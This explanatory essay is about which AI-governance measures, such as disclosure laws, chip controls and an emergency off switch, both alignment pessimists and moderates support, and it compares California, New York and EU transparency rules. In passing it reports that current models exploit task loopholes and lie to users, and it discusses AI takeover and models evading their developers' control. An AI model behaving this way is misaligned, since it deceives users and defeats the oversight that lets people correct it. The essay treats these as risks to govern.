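# Policy measures supported by both alignment pessimists and moderates

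## Who alignment pessimists and moderates are, and what each wants from governments

Alignment means getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, even when it is highly capable. Some researchers believe that a failure of alignment in a very capable system could kill everyone or permanently disempower humanity, but they disagree about how likely that failure is. Alignment pessimists think it very unlikely that anyone will align superintelligence in time on the present course, so they want to halt development. Moderates take catastrophic risk seriously but think careful development has a fair chance of succeeding, so they want safeguards or conditional limits. These positions are regions of a spectrum, and some people's views don't fit neatly on it. Both groups still support several of the same government measures, including disclosure laws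 for AI companies, controls on chip exports and preparations for an emergency stop.

Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, though several companies say they aim to build it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims of their own and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause loss of control. They would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown, among other things.

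### Why people who fear the same outcome disagree

Much of the difficulty comes from how developers make these models. A training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, and a model's behaviour emerges from them rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or edit the weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Moderates accept most of this but disagree with pessimists about what follows from it.

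Researchers draw different lessons from existing models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger (posting as evhub), who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably pick the considered values of one of them, Claude 3 Opus, over those of a median human, but he remained very worried about later models. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, are more pessimistic about what models of the same period show. Users can still talk these models into outputs that developers tried to prevent, and the models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users. Scher and colleagues argue that if developers cannot fix these problems, they are not on track to fix far harder ones.

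Engineers normally learn from failures, but pessimists also think the hardest alignment problems will show up only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. How much this matters depends partly on how fast AI improves. If AI takes over AI research, capabilities could go from roughly human to far beyond it within months or a few years, and lessons from weaker systems might not carry over. With slower progress, developers could test each generation and use it to help align the next. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, agrees that loss of control is a mistake one can make only once, but he still wants to try using each generation to align the next. He would first gain confidence in the systems that start the acceleration, because those systems will build and align their successors.

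Another disagreement is over whether the people and institutions involved are capable of aligning superintelligence. In an August 2026 debate, recorded in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, opened by saying that the task is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the organisation Resolution, raised his hand high, the debaters' signal for strong disagreement.

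### From an international halt to conditional limits

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, are at the pessimistic end. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote, in an ostensible April Fool's joke, that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". Kraus quotes the line in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its thesis. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) put MIRI's position a little more carefully, writing that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present understanding and methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

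Their preferred policy is an international halt to frontier AI development, led by the United States and China and lasting until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, possibly decades. People could keep using existing AI, and narrow systems for medical research could continue. MIRI has drafted a treaty along these lines. If a halt is not yet politically feasible, MIRI's *Summary* recommends starting with an "off switch", the capacity to stop frontier development across countries on demand. Campaigners outside MIRI also want a ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot.

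Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and the most cited living scientist, is somewhere between the pessimists and the moderates. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) reports that he praised the MIRI book. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems are not capable of causing loss of control.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is probably the most prominent moderate. In a January 2026 essay, he criticised AI "doomerism" for its exaggerated language and argued that governments should start with transparency legislation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). By August he supported AI testing and a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf, according to Ma's *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*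 (2026). In September he called for companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier, with more outside observers, according to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). His position changed considerably between January and September, but he did not call for a halt.

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be misaligned. Greenblatt rates the danger higher than Amodei does, but he puts much of his effort into making development safer. Moderates roughly agree on outside testing of frontier models, safeguards that match the dangers found in testing, and limits that take effect when a model shows signs of danger. Todd calls those signs red lines. Crossing one might trigger a report to government, the shutdown of a model or a broader slowdown.

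The labels fit some people badly, because they hold positions at AI companies but make statements that could have come from MIRI. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the same month, wrote that he expects humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if anyone builds it before alignment methods become more robust. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports both remarks.

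### What the probability estimates measure

Researchers call their personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe "p(doom)", but they define doom differently. Some mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher specifies which outcomes it covers.

In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times reporter recalls Yudkowsky's figure below from their first meeting. Soares gave his to The Times of London, as reported in *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Greenblatt gave both of his in conversation with Shlegeris on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Amodei gave his in answer to a question on stage, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Scher and colleagues quote Bengio's estimate, and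 Axios gives Hinton's and Hubinger's.

| Who | When | Estimate | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Before September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter he was talking to |
| Nate Soares | August 2025 | At least 95% | Human extinction, if current trends continue |
| Ryan Greenblatt | Undated podcast | 50% | Something goes catastrophically wrong, including AI takeover and power grabs by people |
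| Ryan Greenblatt | Undated podcast | 35% | Misaligned AI takes over |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | AI goes "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported September 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |

Few of these rows are directly comparable. Soares's estimate is conditional on current trends continuing, which he is campaigning to prevent, while Greenblatt's estimates are unconditional. Amodei, who said he hated the term p(doom), was asked about the destruction of humanity and replied with a vaguer phrase. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, has given inconsistent estimates. Bensinger and colleagues quote him putting the risk at 10% over 20 years and, on another occasion, at more than 50%. He told CNN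 that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess".

Careless reporting can overstate agreement with pessimists. The article that reported Soares's 95% estimate added that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three AI companies share his view. But they had only signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction deserves global priority, which someone who puts the risk at 5% could also sign.

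Some people reject the whole discussion. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill other people. But concern extends beyond a few well-known people. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

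Another set of Greenblatt's estimates may be the most useful for policy. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% in the scenario with the most will to act and at 75% in the one where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt's view of the technology is the same in both scenarios, but the estimates span most of the range between moderates and pessimists, depending on what companies and governments do.

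### Why similar odds lead to different policies

*Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Imagining the Digital Future, January 2026) estimates that human disempowerment and extinction could be more likely than not, which is close to Greenblatt's 50%, and concludes that the main thing to do now is ban the development of more powerful AI internationally. Greenblatt's 2025 plans, written for scenarios with limited institutional support, instead direct most effort towards the staff and leaders of AI companies. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Hubinger, who works at a frontier AI company, gives an estimate that meets this threshold.

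A person's estimate of the risk only loosely predicts which policies they support, because people also disagree about how to weigh what a halt would sacrifice. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposal would forgo some benefits of AI, give up the American lead and open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries more authoritarian risk. Anyone who fears power grabs by governments, as Greenblatt does, has a reason to be wary of giving governments authority over the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. To someone who doubts that Beijing would sign a treaty or keep to it, a halt therefore looks like surrendering the lead. Todd answers that China is behind and so has more to gain from a deal. Amodei says AI companies will win public trust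 only by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer, and a long halt could delay those benefits.

The policies people want from governments also depend on when they expect superintelligence. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) called for "aggressive pacing" or a pause within 6 to 12 months. His median date for superintelligence, if nobody slows development, is perhaps early 2028. Someone who thought alignment equally hard but expected superintelligence in 2045 would have less reason to want either measure so soon.

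### Why chips matter to policy

Governments can track computing hardware more easily than algorithms, which can be carried out of a laboratory on a memory stick. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that are hard to hide. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. At that price, ten thousand would cost more than $300 million, excluding the building and electricity.

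Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies the machines that print their circuits. A government with influence over those firms can restrict who buys the chips and can trace new ones from the factory onwards. MIRI calls the supply chain brittle and warns that controls on chips will become much less promising if the supply chain expands. Better algorithms could also weaken the controls, because they let developers reach the same capability with less hardware.

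### The measures both camps back

A common-ground measure is a policy that pessimists and moderates both prefer to no action, even if for different reasons. Todd chose his priorities in this spirit, looking for steps that help, or at least do little harm, from many points of view. MIRI similarly expects an off switch to appeal to people whose worries range well beyond extinction. Neither camp is unanimous, but the following measures have supporters in both:

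- Transparency mandates require developers to publish or report their safety plans, tests and risks.
- Incident reporting tells authorities when an AI system has caused serious harm, come close to it or escaped its developer's control.
- Whistleblower protection shields employees who report dangers from retaliation.
- Export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to specified countries.
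- Location verification checks where an AI chip physically is.
- An off switch consists of the technology, laws and institutions that countries would need to stop frontier development together, whether or not they ever do so.
- Model shutdown power, which the press calls a kill switch, lets a government order a company to restrict or switch off a particular AI model.
- The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, and strong public support.

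## What it takes for a measure to appeal to both camps

Both camps have to prefer a common-ground measure to no action, given their own estimates of the danger, but neither has to rank it first. A pessimist can support a disclosure law while thinking it inadequate, and a moderate can support the same law while hoping that nothing stricter follows. The definition assumes that the alternative is no action, so someone who thought a weak law would use up the political will for a strong one might reasonably oppose the weak law.

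### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on why

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) called this kind of agreement an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a result and a narrow explanation for it but leave out their deeper principles. For example, some people may vote for a law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because the species keep ecosystems stable, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

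One of Sunstein's examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for American federal courts. Some people urged its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment they deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that would deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in sentences to crime rates. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had been giving.

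Sunstein thinks such agreements make defeat easier to bear, because the losers "lose a decision, but not the world". Similarly, a pessimist can back incident reporting without conceding that alignment might be easy. But agreement doesn't make a rule good. Sunstein points out that the commission may have built past judges' ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines.

In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, the philosopher John Rawls (1987) asked how citizens with opposed religions and philosophies could share a constitution for generations. In an overlapping consensus, they all affirm the same conception of justice on moral grounds. Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that rests on the parties' interests and lasts only while circumstances favour it. He hoped that people who disagree on particulars could agree on abstractions, whereas Sunstein was more interested in how people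 settle particular cases despite disagreeing on principles.

Pessimists and moderates are closer to Sunstein's case. They mostly share the value that matters here, since neither camp wants AI to kill everyone, and they differ largely in their forecasts. That makes agreement easier to reach than between rival religions, but possibly less stable, because one surprising model could suddenly change a forecast. Stix and Maas (2021), who brought Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended such agreements where a dispute looks intractable and the practical problem is urgent, but warned that people who skip the underlying dispute may not know where their agreement will break down. They called such an agreement a stopgap. If two groups settle on one policy too early, they may cut short a conversation that would have led them both to a better one.

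### Four ways to win over both camps

A measure can appeal to both camps because it produces information, preserves an option, gains time or expresses a shared value. Many measures do more than one of these. Governments that track chips, for example, learn who could train a frontier model and can more easily stop them.

Information appeals to both sides because each expects it to prove them right. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) proves a version of this for people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If two such people start with different beliefs, each expects new information to move the other's belief, on average, towards their own starting belief, and expects more informative evidence to move it further. The theorem requires some technical conditions, which any test meets when the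 question has only two possible answers, such as whether alignment will fail.

Suppose a pessimist puts the chance that alignment will fail at 80% and a moderate puts it at 10%. A safety test has an 80% chance of a bad result if alignment will fail and a 20% chance if it won't. A bad result would raise the moderate's estimate to 31%, and a good one would lower it to 3%. The pessimist thinks a bad result is likely and expects the moderate's estimate to rise to about 22% on average. The moderate thinks a good result is likely and expects the pessimist's estimate to fall to about 61% on average. Each expects the test to move the other's estimate closer to their own, and neither expects their own to change on average, so both want the test.

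The theorem assumes that both people agree on how likely each result is in each kind of world, but with AI they often disagree about this. Hubinger and MIRI's researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from models of the same period, and a pessimist who expects the worst problems to appear only in far more capable systems will learn little from a test that finds no problems in a weaker one. Both camps may therefore support a testing law and still disagree just as much after seeing the results.

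Preserving an option means keeping it possible to do something later without deciding now whether to do it. The capacity to halt frontier development is the most ambitious example, but careful wording of a law can also preserve options. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that lawmakers passed in the summer of 2024. The bill, which was later vetoed, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a leading reasoning model, and had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the threshold would have taken a new bill. If the law had instead let an agency define which models it covered, the agency could have updated the definition much faster.

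Buying time has a larger downside, because delaying AI also delays its benefits. In the comments on Tabarrok's blog post *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Matthew Barnett and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, debated what a one-year pause would have to achieve. About 0.7% of people die each year. If advanced AI could have saved them, a one-year pause has to cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. Kokotajlo accepted that threshold for anyone who mainly cares about people alive today. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would need the pause to prevent about one catastrophe in 14, while preventing one in 100 would be enough for someone who puts it at 80%.

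Kokotajlo thought a pause would easily clear the bar if it were timed for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can. He guessed that such a pause would improve the odds by at least ten percentage points and provide roughly half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett thought a pause could plausibly clear the bar but doubted people's explanations of how it would make AI safer. Todd also sees a short, well-timed delay as very different from an indefinite pause, and would like an acceleration that might otherwise take 3 to 12 months to be spread over ten years. Moderates might use the time to test and align each new generation of models, while pessimists might use it to negotiate a longer halt.

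A statement of shared values is the easiest to sign, because it leaves open what anyone has to do. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers agreements on abstractions such as freedom of speech crucial to making constitutions. American legislators have similarly created large agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to work out what that means. Stix and Maas warn that a call for "responsible AI development" might hide a disagreement without producing any policy, which they describe as the worst of both worlds. They recommend tying agreements to something concrete, such as certification with named safety tests. Their historical model is a group of scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s. The group maintained a strong consensus on specific policy goals and helped prepare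 the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

### A worked example

Two people can disagree about halting AI development and still agree on preparing to halt it. Suppose that an alignment failure would cause a catastrophe with 1,000 units of harm. The pessimist puts the chance of failure at 0.8, and the moderate puts it at 0.1. Halting now would cause 200 units of harm and avert 90% of failures. The pessimist expects a halt to prevent 0.8 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 720 units of harm, for a net gain of 520. The moderate expects it to prevent 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 90, for a net loss of 110.

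Preparing for a halt costs 10. In 30% of the worlds where alignment would fail, a clear warning arrives in time. Governments then halt development at a cost of 200 and avert the whole loss, for a net gain of 800. Preparation is worth 0.8 × 0.3 × 800 − 10 = 182 to the pessimist and 0.1 × 0.3 × 800 − 10 = 14 to the moderate. The moderate's gain is small, but both prefer preparing to doing nothing.

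The alarm may also go off in safe worlds, where alignment would have succeeded. Each false alarm causes a needless halt, which loses 200. The moderate thinks 90% of worlds are safe, so a false-alarm rate of *f* gives the moderate an expected loss of 0.9 × *f* × 200, which exceeds the gain of 14 once *f* passes about 8%. The pessimist thinks only 20% of worlds are safe and would still gain 142 even if the alarm went off in every safe world.

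| Policy | Pessimist's net gain | Moderate's net gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Halt now | +520 | −110 |
| Prepare, no false alarms | +182 | +14 |
| Prepare, false alarms in 10% of safe worlds | +178 | −4 |

So a pessimist and a moderate can agree to build an alarm but disagree about how sensitive to make it. If a more sensitive trigger catches more real failures but also sets off more false alarms, the moderate would want it to catch at least 2.25 percentage points more of the failures for every extra percentage point of false alarms, while the pessimist would accept a sixteenth of a point.

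If the warnings never give false alarms, preparing is better than doing nothing for anyone who puts the chance of failure above about 4%. Halting now is better than doing nothing above 22%, and better than preparing above 29%. Someone who puts the chance at 25% would therefore prefer either policy to doing nothing, but would choose preparing over halting. These thresholds depend entirely on the invented losses, but preparation will appeal to a wider range of people than an immediate halt whenever it requires little sacrifice and the warnings are reasonably reliable.

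Warnings are the weakest part of the example from a pessimist's point of view. The moderate would lose by preparing if warnings came in fewer than 12.5% of failure worlds, while the pessimist would still gain at 2%. A pessimist who expected no warning at all would have no reason to prepare and wait for one, but might still want the machinery to use immediately.

### Proposals built on this logic

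Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while developing the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They base this strategy on four assumptions: that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution might arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that its military uses will force governments to oversee it somehow, and that governments need years to build the capacity to do so.

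They call this "radical optionality" because of how much they think governments should spend on it. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of wasting money, they argue, a 5% chance of helping would justify the cost many times over. Their list includes reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security at AI companies and competitive pay for technical staff. They also want Congress not to override state AI laws until it has settled on a federal approach.

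They think a treaty banning frontier development is a bad idea, and wrote in April 2026 that it had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. But they urge people who disagree and want stricter rules to support their measures while continuing to campaign for more. Bullock (2026) repeated in July that the strategy would not go far enough for such people but would still be better than the status quo.

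The premises used to argue for a measure affect who can support it. An undated web preview by Winter and Bullock lists a fifth assumption, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks, which a pessimist would reject. Their April essay doesn't list this assumption, although they still say there that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

Their list would help a government notice a warning, but they deliberately don't propose wider emergency powers to act on one, even though the worked example depends on such powers. They point to the US government's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials abused powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. But they admit that an executive might need to take the same kinds of action in a real emergency.

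Todd goes further, and his 11 priorities include an off switch and planning how an international slowdown would work, alongside less contentious measures such as independent testing. He wants governments to track computing power so that no company can secretly start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Among measures with broad appeal, he favours those most neglected relative to their potential, especially in the most dangerous scenarios. He also warns that every item on his list could make things worse.

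An earlier agenda looks similar but addressed a different dispute. In *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) wanted to unite "doomers", who fear extinction, with "ethicists", who care more about harms AI already causes, such as surveillance and poor conditions for data workers. They argued that feuding between these groups was weakening opposition to technology lobbyists. They proposed a shared agenda of more expertise in government, better ways of measuring AI risks, independent audits, incident tracking, disclosure and clear legal liability.

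That quarrel was about which harms deserve attention, and pessimists and moderates would both count as doomers in it. A measure can therefore unite pessimists and moderates without uniting the two sides of the quarrel. Chip tracking, for example, might appeal to both pessimists and moderates but would do nothing for someone mainly concerned about employers using AI to screen job applicants. Disclosure and incident tracking have a better chance of uniting everyone.

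### Whether people at 10% and 80% are still natural allies

Some people doubt that the coalition makes sense. Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* argues that governments are poor stewards of AI risk because they have little incentive to care about long-term global costs and strong incentives to advance AI for their own purposes. Commenting on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo went further. He wrote that people who put the risk at 10% had until recently been natural allies of people who put it above 80%, but that the regulation the second group considers sufficient might itself cause a catastrophe, either by enabling totalitarianism or by handing alignment to governments that would do it worse than companies. Ngo wasn't sure how likely this was, but thought it was plausibly likely enough to end the alliance.

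In the worked example, suppose that building the machinery for a halt adds a small chance of permanent tyranny, and that tyranny also counts as a loss of 1,000. An added chance of 1.4% would cancel the moderate's gain from preparing, while it would take 18% to cancel the pessimist's. A moderate can therefore have good reason to oppose a precaution that looks obviously worthwhile to a pessimist, even if they agree exactly on how dangerous governments are. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* adds that anyone proposing an AI policy should look for dangers of this kind and should not treat people who raise them as opponents.

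Ngo's argument is about regulation strong enough to satisfy someone who puts the risk at 80%, but most of the measures in question are much weaker. The commenter Orpheus16 replied that people should choose allies based on the policies they want, regardless of their risk estimates, and that there were many options between almost no regulation and a full pause, including emergency preparedness, licensing and reporting requirements. Kokotajlo asked which rules seriously proposed by people with estimates above 80% would bring the dangers Ngo described.

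Ngo's objection is therefore best applied to one measure at a time, by asking how much power it would give a government and how easily officials could misuse it. Officials could do very little harm with a rule that companies publish their test results, but a lot with the authority to shut down data centres. Kokotajlo's proposals cover most of that range. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, which he thought would make a secret AGI project impossible, and to publish their reasons for believing that those systems have the intended goals. He also thought some kinds of regulation would make totalitarianism less likely. At the other extreme, he suggested allowing AGI research only in a single United Nations project, where member countries would vote on each major training run. Someone at 10% could easily support the public reporting and still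 see the UN project as the kind of danger Ngo had in mind.

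## Laws that make AI developers disclose their safety practices

Transparency laws are among the mildest measures that both camps support. The simplest of these laws let companies build and release what they like, as long as they disclose the dangers. California, New York and the European Union (EU) have each adopted a transparency law for frontier AI, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois.

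### What a law can require

Most of these laws start with the safety framework, a company's written plan for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. A framework typically names the capabilities that would worry the company, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will apply when a model reaches them. Publishing the framework lets anyone check whether the company does what it promised.

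A law can also require developers to report test results for each new model before or at release, showing what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Companies already publish summaries of these results, called system cards. A regulator can ask for more, including test transcripts, some of which would help criminals or competitors if made public.

Reports on internal use cover models that a company runs but has not released. They matter most to people who worry about loss of control, because a company might use its most capable model for its own AI research long before selling it. Outsiders can't test such a model, and the reports go to officials in confidence.

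Finally, a government can require developers to report large training runs, so that it knows when a more capable model may be coming. Some pessimists doubt that reporting achieves much by itself, but a government could not enforce a limit on training without knowing who was training large models. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required American companies to report their largest runs, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the Act's computing threshold.

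### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a better alternative. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, used their "trust, but verify" approach to expand another bill, SB 53, as described in his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

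The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP), counting any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take between nine and ten months to perform that many operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", meaning developers of such models that had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

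A large developer must publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

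When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

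The company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment covering internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They have to explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

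Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include a company breaking its own framework or making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it made those statements reasonably and in good faith.

The revenue threshold leaves a gap that should worry pessimists. A start-up could raise billions of dollars from investors, train the most capable model in the world and sell nothing. It would not count as a large developer, so it would not need a framework or have to report on internal use. It also would not have to produce a release report until it made the model available to others. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

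### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version, which closely tracks California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so companies had no duties under it as of early December 2026.

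The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the thresholds, definition of catastrophic risk and ten framework topics from California's law. But it requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, whereas California's law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" it. New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

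New York also sets up a specialised regulator within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. A company needs this office's agreement to depart from quarterly reports on internal use. A large developer must file a statement listing its owners and contacts in order to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day without one. The office may also write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so disclosure in New York could expand without a new law.

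MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version of the law dropped the third-party audits required in earlier drafts and lowered the fines.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that come with frontier capabilities. Developers can show compliance through a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that don't sign it must show compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 21 companies have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

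The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. It sets no minimum revenue, though the code allows smaller companies simpler ways to comply. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it.

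Yoshua Bengio, whose views fall between those of the pessimists and the moderates, was one of those experts. Under the chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, companies disclose much more than the American laws require, but mostly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Each company gives the office its unredacted framework, including its estimate of when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far.

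By the time a company puts a model on the market, it must also give the office a Model Report, with redactions only where national security laws require them. In the report, the company has to justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. For its most capable models, the company normally has to update the report at least every six months.

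Companies disclose far less to the public. They publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out commercially sensitive information.

Companies have had duties under this part of the Act since 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

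| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and safety chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Revenue needed for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Framework | Public, with redactions | Public and detailed, with redactions | AI Office in full, public summary if necessary |
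| Test results | Public summary | Public summary | AI Office in full, public summary if necessary |
| Internal use | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | Confidential summaries, normally quarterly | No separate report |
| Notice of large training runs | None | None for individual runs | Within two weeks |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office | European Commission |
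| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with revenues of $20 billion a year, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million in California (0.005% of revenue) and $600 million in the EU. An American fine alone would hardly deter such a company, but a lawsuit accusing it of lying about catastrophic risk might.

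The regimes also differ in how easily officials can update them. The weakness of SB 1047's fixed threshold was that it was hard to update. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from January 2027, but only legislators can make them. The European Commission can change its computing threshold itself.

### Why each camp wants disclosure

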